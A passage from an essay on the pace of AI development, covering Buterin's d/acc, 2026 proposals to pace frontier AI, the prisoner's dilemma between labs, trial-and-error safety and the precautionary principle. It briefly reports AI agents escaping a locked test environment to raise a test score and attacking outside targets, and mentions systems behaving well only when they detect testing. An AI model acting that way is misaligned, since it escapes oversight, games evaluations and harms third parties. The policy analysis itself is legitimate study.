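Buterin turned Bostrom's idea into a programme for engineers and investors in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" in d/acc can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has brought enormous benefits and that even a decade of delay is very costly. But he doesn't believe that the pursuit of profit will automatically choose the right technologies. He favours those that make it easier to defend than to attack, preferably without giving anyone central control. He cites Switzerland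 as a society that could stay free and decentralised partly because it was hard to invade. His examples include:

- air filters, wastewater testing and quickly made vaccines against epidemics
- encryption, and proofs that let people confirm a fact without revealing the data behind it
- Community Notes, a system that lets users of the social network X correct misleading posts
- local power and communications that keep working in a war or disaster

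Buterin considers AI different from other technologies because it could surpass people and take control from them. He doesn't want a single world body to build it, but he doubts that many competing AI systems would stay evenly matched. He prefers tools that extend human thinking, perhaps including direct brain-computer connections. In polls on Twitter, he asked whether people would rather let one group monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay it by ten years for everyone. A majority chose delay in all nine versions. Nielsen points out that many of Buterin's followers are interested in alternatives to state-run money, so they were likely to distrust central control.

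Nielsen admires the essay but objects that most technologies have both protective and harmful uses, and that countries with nuclear weapons have often described them as defensive. It is also unclear who would pay for d/acc. Safety is a public good, meaning people benefit whether or not they pay, so companies supply too little of it. Covid vaccine makers kept almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Buterin appeals to engineers' values but doesn't explain how to change the market.

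His most serious objection concerns "recipes for ruin", technologies that would be easy to make and could destroy civilisation. If such recipes exist, no defence may be good enough, and the only protection would be not discovering them. Nobody knows whether they exist. D/acc makes sense if they don't, but would otherwise also have to stop some research.

Buterin later moved somewhat in this direction. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that industrial AI chips could require weekly permission from three international bodies. In an emergency, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

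### When the same AI system protects and attacks

Differential development is easiest when protective and dangerous research are separate projects. For example, a government can fund a vaccine laboratory and close a weapons laboratory. But an AI system that can design a vaccine may also be able to design a virus, and a system that finds security flaws is useful to both the software's owner and an attacker.

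Developers can still separate beneficial uses from harmful ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This gives defenders a head start, but only until someone gets round the safeguards, steals the model or builds an equally good one without restrictions.

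The value of the head start depends on the field. A software company can often repair a flaw soon after learning about it, but Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warn that people might not be able to develop protective equipment or other defences against biological viruses in time. The same improvement in a general AI system could therefore help defenders in computing and attackers in biology.

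Research on making AI safe is hard to separate from research on making it more capable. Safety researchers helped develop a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. OpenAI then used this method to build ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race. Anyone who wants to slow capabilities research but exempt safety research has to decide which category such work belongs in.

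### The campaign to pace frontier AI

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when companies in a country, or worldwide, develop AI above a specified level of capability. This makes pacing a policy about when a technology arrives, so its supporters can accept Bostrom's conjecture.

The campaign began after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents had escaped from a locked test environment to get a better score on a security test. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had more than 1,200 signatures the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Willison (2026) puts the total at 1,324,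 including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The signers of the frontier lab employees' open letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would require, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz reproduces their explanation that competition puts intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

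The choice between slowing down and racing is often a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has reflected this logic by allowing the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*).

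The incentives change if racing is also dangerous for the company that does it. If the risk of disaster reduced the payoff from racing alone to 2.5, a company that trusted its rival to slow down would do better by slowing down too. Evidence of danger and ways to check on rivals could then be enough to keep both companies to an agreement.

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons, that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had worked together to attack outside targets. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models, by contrast, offer plenty to study, and he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

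1. Companies give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. In *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, Singh (2026) reports that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's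 *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding abilities from the public would not address risks that arise inside a company, such as agents escaping from a test.

### What the November plan would do

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law for frontier companies that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess a model when they start training it or using it internally, rather than waiting until its release. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

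Two further rules would directly limit speed. Companies would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. They also could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, the length of each round of self-improvement. A 60-day wait allows at most six rounds a year, and a 90-day wait at most four, however fast the AI systems work. But a company can still make a lot of progress within each round and keep using its older models for research during the wait.

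Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the 60-to-90-day wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improved model. Under these assumptions, he estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty.

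Anthropic also took smaller steps on its own. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. In Lifland's model, applying the 14-day wait throughout the transition delays the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week postponement delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues during the postponement.

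Outsiders can't easily confirm even these steps. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining and that the company decides what counts as exempt safety work. Embedded evaluators could check both, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

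It is also hard to tell when a model has crossed a capability threshold. Nathan Lambert argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because counting chips is easier than judging abilities.

How long a slowdown delays a new ability also depends on who takes part. If one company stops alone, the delay lasts only until its closest rival develops the ability. If every American company stops, it lasts until a Chinese company catches up. Lifland believes making superintelligent AI safe will take many years and that the American lead over China is far shorter. He therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and negotiate an agreement with China.

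His group's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes such an agreement, with a pause of a couple of years and measures to detect cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares parts of it to a fairy tale because it requires leaders to put aside greed and rivalry, though the plan also expects unprecedented economic growth. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders instead want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

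### Why governments and critics object

According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Donald Trump rejected the September proposal because "whoever wins AI wins". This reasoning applies Vinge's view of competition to countries and assumes that the winner's lead will last.

On 29 September Trump persuaded six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page commitment to self-regulation, with outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Amodei signed but called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success, saying the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. He dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders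 beg*, December 2026).

Sacks's main alternative is product liability. His position is close to Hayek's, since it leaves companies free to experiment. Amodei wants to keep liability but doubts that it is enough alone. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also supported the accord and argued that safety and innovation go together because "safety is how trust is earned". His argument relies on markets to select safe products, which works only if customers can recognise them. A slowdown might also lead companies to buy Nvidia's chips more slowly.

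China's foreign ministry also rejected Amodei's proposal. Alberto quotes the official reply, which compared it to a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, called it an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This accusation extends Mokyr's theory of vested interests to countries, with the leading country protecting its position as guilds did. The accusation has some basis, since Amodei combines his offer of cooperation with controls on chip exports and wants to stop authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

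American critics make a similar charge against the companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that rich companies can afford evaluators and paperwork that would ruin a newcomer. It also questions the evaluators' independence, because one of them, METR, gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

The details of Anthropic's June 2026 framework weaken the charge, though it remains plausible. The framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, so small companies would be exempt. The waiting period would mostly restrain whoever is ahead, which gives the others time to catch up. A rule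 against open-weight models would protect the leaders much more, but Willison quotes a statement that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban" on them.

O'Callahan, who signed the July letter, says in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that all the signers he knows are sincere. But a sincere proposal can still help established companies. The best way to check whether it would is to read what the law would require, from whom and at what cost.

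Public opinion is also an obstacle for opponents of pacing. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. A strong AI law might well win the 60 Senate votes it needs to reach a final vote, but overriding a Trump veto would be much harder, requiring 67 senators and 290 members of the House.

### The Institute for Progress's middle position

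The Institute for Progress generally wants faster innovation, but it thinks the government should prepare now for a slowdown. Fist and Khan accept that companies are making rapid progress towards automating AI research. They are less sure how much this will speed up AI or whether it will cause severe harm.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government first specify thresholds at which automated research is likely to become dangerous. A company that crossed one would face incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research and into work such as making automation safer or helping people use existing AI. The Institute for Progress calls this an "if-then" policy, since nothing slows down unless the danger appears.

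This approach treats innovation as a series of steps that can move at different speeds. A company can spend less on inventing the next model while hospitals and factories adopt the current one faster. Weak links in the economy make this attractive. Fist and colleagues would also avoid rules that penalise cautious companies or that officials could easily misuse. Their recommendations include better ways to verify agreements, stronger defences against AI-driven disruption and a longer American lead over China.

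They admit that they don't know whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh the drawbacks, though much of what they recommend would be useful either way. But the policy depends on someone recognising a dangerous threshold before a company passes it, and progress could be fastest just when that judgement is most urgent.

### What AI researchers change

In Price's orchard, AI systems that do research are extra pickers. If 10,000 pickers, rather than 1,000, each reach for one of the 1,000 apples, they will probably leave none on the tree. The chance that somebody else reaches for the same apple as a given picker rises from 63% to more than 99.99%. These figures assume that the pickers choose independently, but copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. The copies might leave more apples unpicked, but two companies with similar models would be even more likely to pick the same ones.

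Secrecy therefore delays competitors less when AI does the research. It did not delay them much even when people did most of the work. OpenAI kept the training method secret when it released its first reasoning model in September 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for building a comparable model four months later.

Better algorithms also weaken rules based on computing power. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, training that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^24 in two years. California's law SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer. For this reason, Anthropic's framework would eventually replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds.

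A limit on research chips, like the one Lifland proposes, might last longer. Its effect depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments, and Whitfill and Wu could not determine this from their data.

Chips are still much easier to control than ideas. One Dutch company, ASML, makes nearly all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Only a handful of companies can afford the data centres for frontier research. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants to strengthen this control by restricting chip exports and China's remote access to data centres.

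This control doesn't work on models that anyone can already download. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that training produces, so users can run and change the models on their own machines, and nobody can recall them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. The gap was larger in cybersecurity, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

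If these gaps held, defenders would have a few months to prepare for each new ability before anyone could download a model that had it. A 90-day wait that applied only to American companies could use up most of the general lead, unless the followers slowed down too.

That depends partly on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official called it the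 main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

If the American official is right, Chinese companies depend on American models to make progress, and slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If Chinese companies improve mainly through their own research, they would keep advancing and could overtake the United States if it slowed down alone. Preventing distillation would help the United States keep its lead, but it would also make Chinese companies less dependent on American progress, so a later American slowdown would slow them less.

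## Learning from mistakes when change is fast

Most accelerationists accept that new technologies do some harm. They expect people to discover the harm through use and then correct it, so they think delaying AI would mainly delay the lessons. This kind of trial and error has worked often enough that anyone who wants to treat AI differently has to explain why it would fail for AI.

### Trial and error as a route to safety

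The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best case for this view in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He compared anticipation, which means predicting and preventing harm, with resilience, which means recovering from harm and learning from it. In an article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky argue that anticipation works only when people know what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making something else worse. Resilience takes less foresight because it relies on wealth, knowledge and organisation, which people can use against problems nobody predicted.

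Economic growth supplies those resources. The Wildavskys cite an estimate that a 15% rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risks about as much as removing every hazard from the workplace. The yearly US death rate from pneumonia and influenza fell from 184 to 22 per 100,000 people between the early 1900s and 2003, while industry kept introducing new machines and chemicals.

Aaron Wildavsky also argued that a society stays safe as a whole only if its parts take risks. Short (1990) explains in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* that, under this "rule of sacrifice", nobody learns to cope with new dangers unless somebody faces small ones. Wildavsky used the phrase "trial without error" for demanding proof that a product is safe before anyone tries it. After a reactor broke down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979) responded in *Trial Without Error* that accidents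 show that risk is part of life.

Jet airliners became safe partly in this way. The first in commercial service, the British de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up in the air, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped its Comet flights, engineers modified every part they suspected, and flights resumed in March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up, killing 21. Investigators then put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the metal split. Repeated flights had caused tiny cracks near the corners of openings in the cabin.

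De Havilland had tested for this kind of fatigue before the Comet entered service. But it had first put the same test section under very high pressure, which happened to strengthen the metal. Anticipation had failed, and manufacturers everywhere built safer aircraft because of what they learned from the crashes. But the government grounded the fleet and paid for the investigation, so the lesson did not come from the market alone.

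The writer Virginia Postrel applied similar reasoning to society as a whole in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). In a passage quoted in *Progress and Its Enemies*, Postrel contrasts stasis, "a regulated, engineered world", with dynamism, "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition". Dynamism still needs rules, and Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, lists the kind Postrel wants. These rules let people act on their own knowledge (Hayek's point about prices), combine simple units in new ways, and make enduring commitments that others can enforce. They also protect criticism and competition, and let groups set their own more specific rules.

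### Responsibility and precaution

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought modern technology had become too powerful for this kind of learning. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that traditional ethics dealt with actions whose effects were close at hand, whereas technology can now change the conditions of life for all later generations. He proposed a new duty to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He thought people may gamble with their own lives but not with the existence of humanity. When stakes are that high and experts disagree, he wanted predictions of disaster to count for more than predictions of great benefit.

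The precautionary principle extends this caution to smaller dangers. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed on a weak form, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against damage that could be serious or irreversible. In 1998, scientists, officials and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, adopted a stronger form that is not limited to serious or irreversible damage and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

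Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak form as a truism. Even a 1-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves serious attention, and no sensible government waits for certainty before acting. But he argues that the strong form forbids every option, including inaction, because every option carries some risk. Keeping a new drug off the market until its maker proves it safe, for example, endangers patients the drug might have saved. He thinks the strong form seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they tend to assume that nature is harmless.

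Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong precautionary principle requires firms to research the risks of their products. This answers part of the objection. A burden of proof determines what happens when evidence is missing, but not how much evidence is enough. No developer can prove that a general-purpose AI system will never do serious harm, so a strict version of the principle would amount to a ban.

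The two sides agree more than they appear to. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accepted that where the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Such difficulties are close to what the governments at Rio meant by irreversible damage. So the two sides mainly disagree about which technologies belong in this exception, and whether frontier AI is one of them.

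### The Collingridge dilemma

It is hard to know which technologies belong there while there is still time to act. David Collingridge pointed out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Entrenchment makes a technology's faults harder to correct but doesn't always prevent correction. The Comet's fault appeared when airlines had few of the aircraft, whereas refrigerators containing CFC gases were all over the world by the time governments agreed to restrict the gases in 1987. Manufacturers had introduced CFCs around 1930, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned about them in 1974, and scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Yet Pueyo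 (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, notes that countries phased out CFCs without major disruption because substitutes were available.

Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that are easy to change if they turn out to be harmful, and to keep looking for signs of harm. Uses of AI vary greatly in how easy they are to change. A company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs only on the company's own servers, but it can't withdraw an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. A hospital that has replaced its clerks with AI might take years to hire and train new clerks.

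These cases suggest three conditions for trial and error to make a technology safer. People have to survive the mistakes, notice them, and respond quickly enough to contain the damage. The Comet met all three. The crashes killed 56 people but threatened no one outside the aircraft, the wreckage was impossible to ignore, and governments could ground every Comet in a day.

### Whether people would survive the mistakes

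Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed all the glass and metal from the world.

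The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts
- countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital interests are at stake
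- people's motives vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global economic output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody can be confident that it is false.

One objection, in the essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. But this makes an attack unlikely only while few people are able to carry one out. Suppose one person in a million would use a catastrophic weapon in a given year if they could make one. The chance of an attack that year would be 0.1% if 1,000 people could make the weapon and 63% if a million could. If ten million could, an attack would be practically certain. AI could therefore increase the danger by giving ordinary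 people an expert's skills, even if no one became more malicious. *The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), from AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, similarly warns that technology is increasing individuals' power to destroy faster than states' power to defend.

The more serious objection is to the remedy. Bostrom argues that a general defence against black balls would require constant surveillance of everyone, everywhere, and much stronger global governance. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, replies that such measures would do great harm if there were no black balls, and that many dangerous technologies are probably dark grey, with effects that depend on the society that uses them. A government with that much power could also become the catastrophe. A reader of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that Bostrom doesn't make surveillance a final recommendation.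 He sees the hypothesis as one reason for it, to weigh against the dangers of tyranny. He also describes narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

Toner's objection is a good reason to reject a worldwide surveillance state, but it doesn't show that people would survive every mistake. History doesn't show this either, because a civilisation that had drawn a black ball would not be around to study its past. Most AI failures are clearly survivable, and people can learn from a faulty chatbot as they did from the Comet. Trial and error is much less suitable for an engineered pandemic or an AI system that people can no longer control, and nobody can safely find out by experiment which mistakes are survivable.

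### Whether people would notice the mistakes

Societies keep getting safer as they introduce new hazards, and Wildavsky inferred from this that the benefits of new technologies outweigh their dangers. Short objects that science discovered many of these hazards rather than introducing them, and that it did so through careful monitoring, much of it by governments. The link between a chemical and a cancer that appears 20 years later isn't obvious, so somebody has to keep records for decades and compare people who were exposed with people who weren't. Resilience therefore depends on a good deal of anticipation, because people have to decide what to monitor before they know what they will find.

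AI mistakes can be especially hard to see. If an AI system doing research makes a subtle error in a training method, its successors may inherit the error and then help to check the next generation. A system that pursues the wrong goal may behave well when it detects that it is being tested. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a gradual loss of human influence in which each replacement of a person by a machine might look sensible on its own, so an investigator would have no single moment to examine.

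Developers can use AI to check AI, but that works best if the systems fail independently. Suppose two checkers each miss one fault in 100. Together they will miss only one in 10,000 if their mistakes are unrelated, but may still miss one in 100 if the second is a copy with the same blind spots. Wildavsky's case for competition and backup systems also relied on independence, which Short warns breaks down in large, tightly connected systems. An economy that runs on a few similar models would be one of these.

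Some remedies need no central control. Toner recommends transparency, whistleblower protection and independent audits, which all fit Postrel's rule about protecting criticism. They would improve the odds of finding a fault, although an auditor still needs a test that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

### Whether the response would come in time

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect advanced AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate, they imagine the events since 1925 happening ten times as fast. In that version, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the project to build one, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if the leaders had been forced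 to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a far riskier course.

If everything went ten times as fast, including thought and debate, history would take the same course in less time. The danger comes from technology speeding up more than thought and debate do. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. American regulators must announce a meeting of their expert advisers at least 15 days ahead, a rule that may have delayed the first Covid vaccine. If technology moved ten times as fast, those 15 days would bring as much progress as five months do now.

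The best objection is that research can speed up tenfold without the damage from new technology arriving ten times faster. CFCs took decades to build up in the atmosphere, and greater intelligence would not have made refrigerators leak sooner. Factories still have to make a dangerous product and people still have to buy it, which gives regulators time. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that progress would be slower where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development, and faster in mathematics, computer science and computational biology.

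This makes their tenfold figure doubtful for the world as a whole, but uneven acceleration is still a concern, because dangers that consist of information could speed up more than defences that require factories and patients. Computer attacks can spread within hours, and computational biology could help to design a pathogen, while a vaccine against it would still need a trial.

The response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gives some idea of how fast institutions act. The voluntary White House accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, and binding rules were still only a proposal in November. This was quick compared with the response to CFCs, where 13 years passed between the warning and the treaty. But if AI research were moving ten times as fast, those ten weeks would have contained almost two years of progress at the current pace.

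### How much change people can absorb

People also learn from mistakes only if the lesson still applies the next time. In *Future Shock* (1970), the writer Alvin Toffler argued that too much change in too short a time leaves people disoriented and institutions unable to plan. In game theory, two companies that repeatedly face the same prisoner's dilemma can learn to cooperate, because each can punish the other for cheating. If new technology changes the payoffs before every round, neither company knows what it would gain or lose by cheating, and past rounds no longer help them decide. Rapid change also weakens Postrel's enduring commitments, because a ten-year safety agreement is of little use if the systems it covers are obsolete in ten months.

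Evolution is the accelerationists' favourite example of trial and error, but natural selection preserves good mutations only if new ones don't arrive too fast. The antiviral drug molnupiravir exploits this by making a virus mutate so quickly that its descendants no longer work.

A dynamist can answer that rules may stay stable while technology changes. Contract law and liability for negligence survived electricity, cars and computers because they don't mention particular machines. This is a good argument for writing AI laws in general terms. But courts needed decades to work out how the old principles applied to cars, and people still need enough time to interpret general rules.

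Pueyo, a degrowth researcher, describes a limit to how much innovation a society can assimilate. In most models of innovation, steady economic growth brings more innovations every year. Each can create problems that require new rules or habits. If institutions adapt more slowly than these problems appear, unsolved problems accumulate, even as industry becomes cleaner. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Pueyo cites, describes new crops that improved life in some regions and made it worse in others, and attributes the difference to the institutions already there. Pueyo expects automated innovation to make the problem worse. Competing firms would have to automate their decisions to keep up, and people might no longer understand where the economy was going or why.

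Nobody has measured this limit, and it isn't fixed, since education and better government can raise it. Pueyo's solution, an economy based on solidarity instead of competition, would also require institutions to change very quickly. Pueyo accepts this as a temporary drawback. The argument doesn't require degrowth. If the problem is the number of unfamiliar technologies that arrive at once, a society could build many more houses and solar panels while limiting the pace of frontier AI.

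### Whether AI can speed up the response

Accelerationists reply that AI will also make people better at finding and fixing mistakes. Cheap intelligence is the kind of general resource that Wildavsky thought resilience needs. AI can search for faults, design repairs and help officials read evidence. METR's findings on software security flaws are an early sign of this. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to adopt AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice before the fastest changes begin.

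A simple calculation shows how much of the response would have to speed up. Suppose a harm doubles every year and people take two years to respond. They spend the first year finding the cause and designing a remedy, and the second approving the remedy and putting it into use. Now suppose AI makes the harm spread ten times as fast.

| What AI speeds up | Time for the harm to double | Time to respond | Growth before the response |
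|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 year | 2 years | 4-fold |
| The harm only | 5 weeks | 2 years | 1 million-fold |
| The harm, and finding a remedy | 5 weeks | 13 months | 2,000-fold |
| The harm and the whole response | 5 weeks | 10 weeks | 4-fold |

A real harm would run out of victims before it grew a million-fold, so the middle rows describe damage that is complete before help arrives. Speeding up only half of the response hardly helps, because the other half soon accounts for nearly all the delay. Defence can keep up only if approval and deployment accelerate as much as the danger does. Defenders also need systems that are at least as capable as the ones causing the harm, are available early enough to use, and don't have the same faults. These conditions are most realistic in software and least in biology.

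Governments could act fast enough by letting AI systems approve remedies as well as design them. But people would then be relying on AI to correct AI, with no time to check the corrections.

Exchanges also use automatic pauses to deal with machines that act too fast for people. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. An automatic rule then stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation. The exchange had installed the pause in advance without predicting that particular crash, and the trading programs could not switch it off.

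## Weighing the cost of delay against the cost of haste

The five-second trading pause of 2010 cost investors almost nothing. A pause of several years in AI development could do far more harm if it delayed medicines that would have saved people. Marc Andreessen writes in his manifesto that any "deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented if it had been built "a form of murder" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

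### What Andreessen's argument assumes

The argument is partly right. If a treatment that would save 100,000 people a year arrives a year late, 100,000 people die who would otherwise have lived, and its later arrival doesn't help them. About 62 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million preventable deaths.

But Andreessen assumes that these benefits come from the kinds of AI that people want to slow. Another Fortune article raised the question of whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Most supporters of pacing want to limit the most capable general systems, which would not necessarily delay programs that read scans or predict the shapes of proteins. And if promising drugs already wait for clinical trials, finding more of them sooner saves few lives.

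He also assumes that going faster does not increase the danger. Suppose that developing AI a year sooner saved those six million people but raised the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the expected loss would be about eight million lives, more than the six million saved. Anyone who calls deaths caused by delay murder would have to say the same of deaths caused by haste.

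### Astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with a much larger estimate of the loss from delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10 trillion stars. If ten billion people could eventually live around each one, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than 10 trillion possible lives. If computers could run human minds, the figure would be about 10^29 lives a second.

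Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though this argument seems to favor going as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1% of the whole future, or 10 million years out of every billion. A utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept a delay of over 10 million years in exchange for that increase.

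This comparison depends mainly on how long the future lasts and whether later lives count as much as earlier ones. The size of the universe has little effect. If people discounted the future by 1% a year, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth only about one year of delay. Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually reject such discounting.

The same paper reaches a different conclusion for people with a person-affecting view, who care about those who exist now or will exist anyway and see no loss in lives that never begin. For them, extinction is terrible mainly because it would cut short the lives of people alive at the time. If advanced technology could stop ageing, they would want it to arrive before they died, so they would have to balance speed against safety.

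### State risk and transition risk

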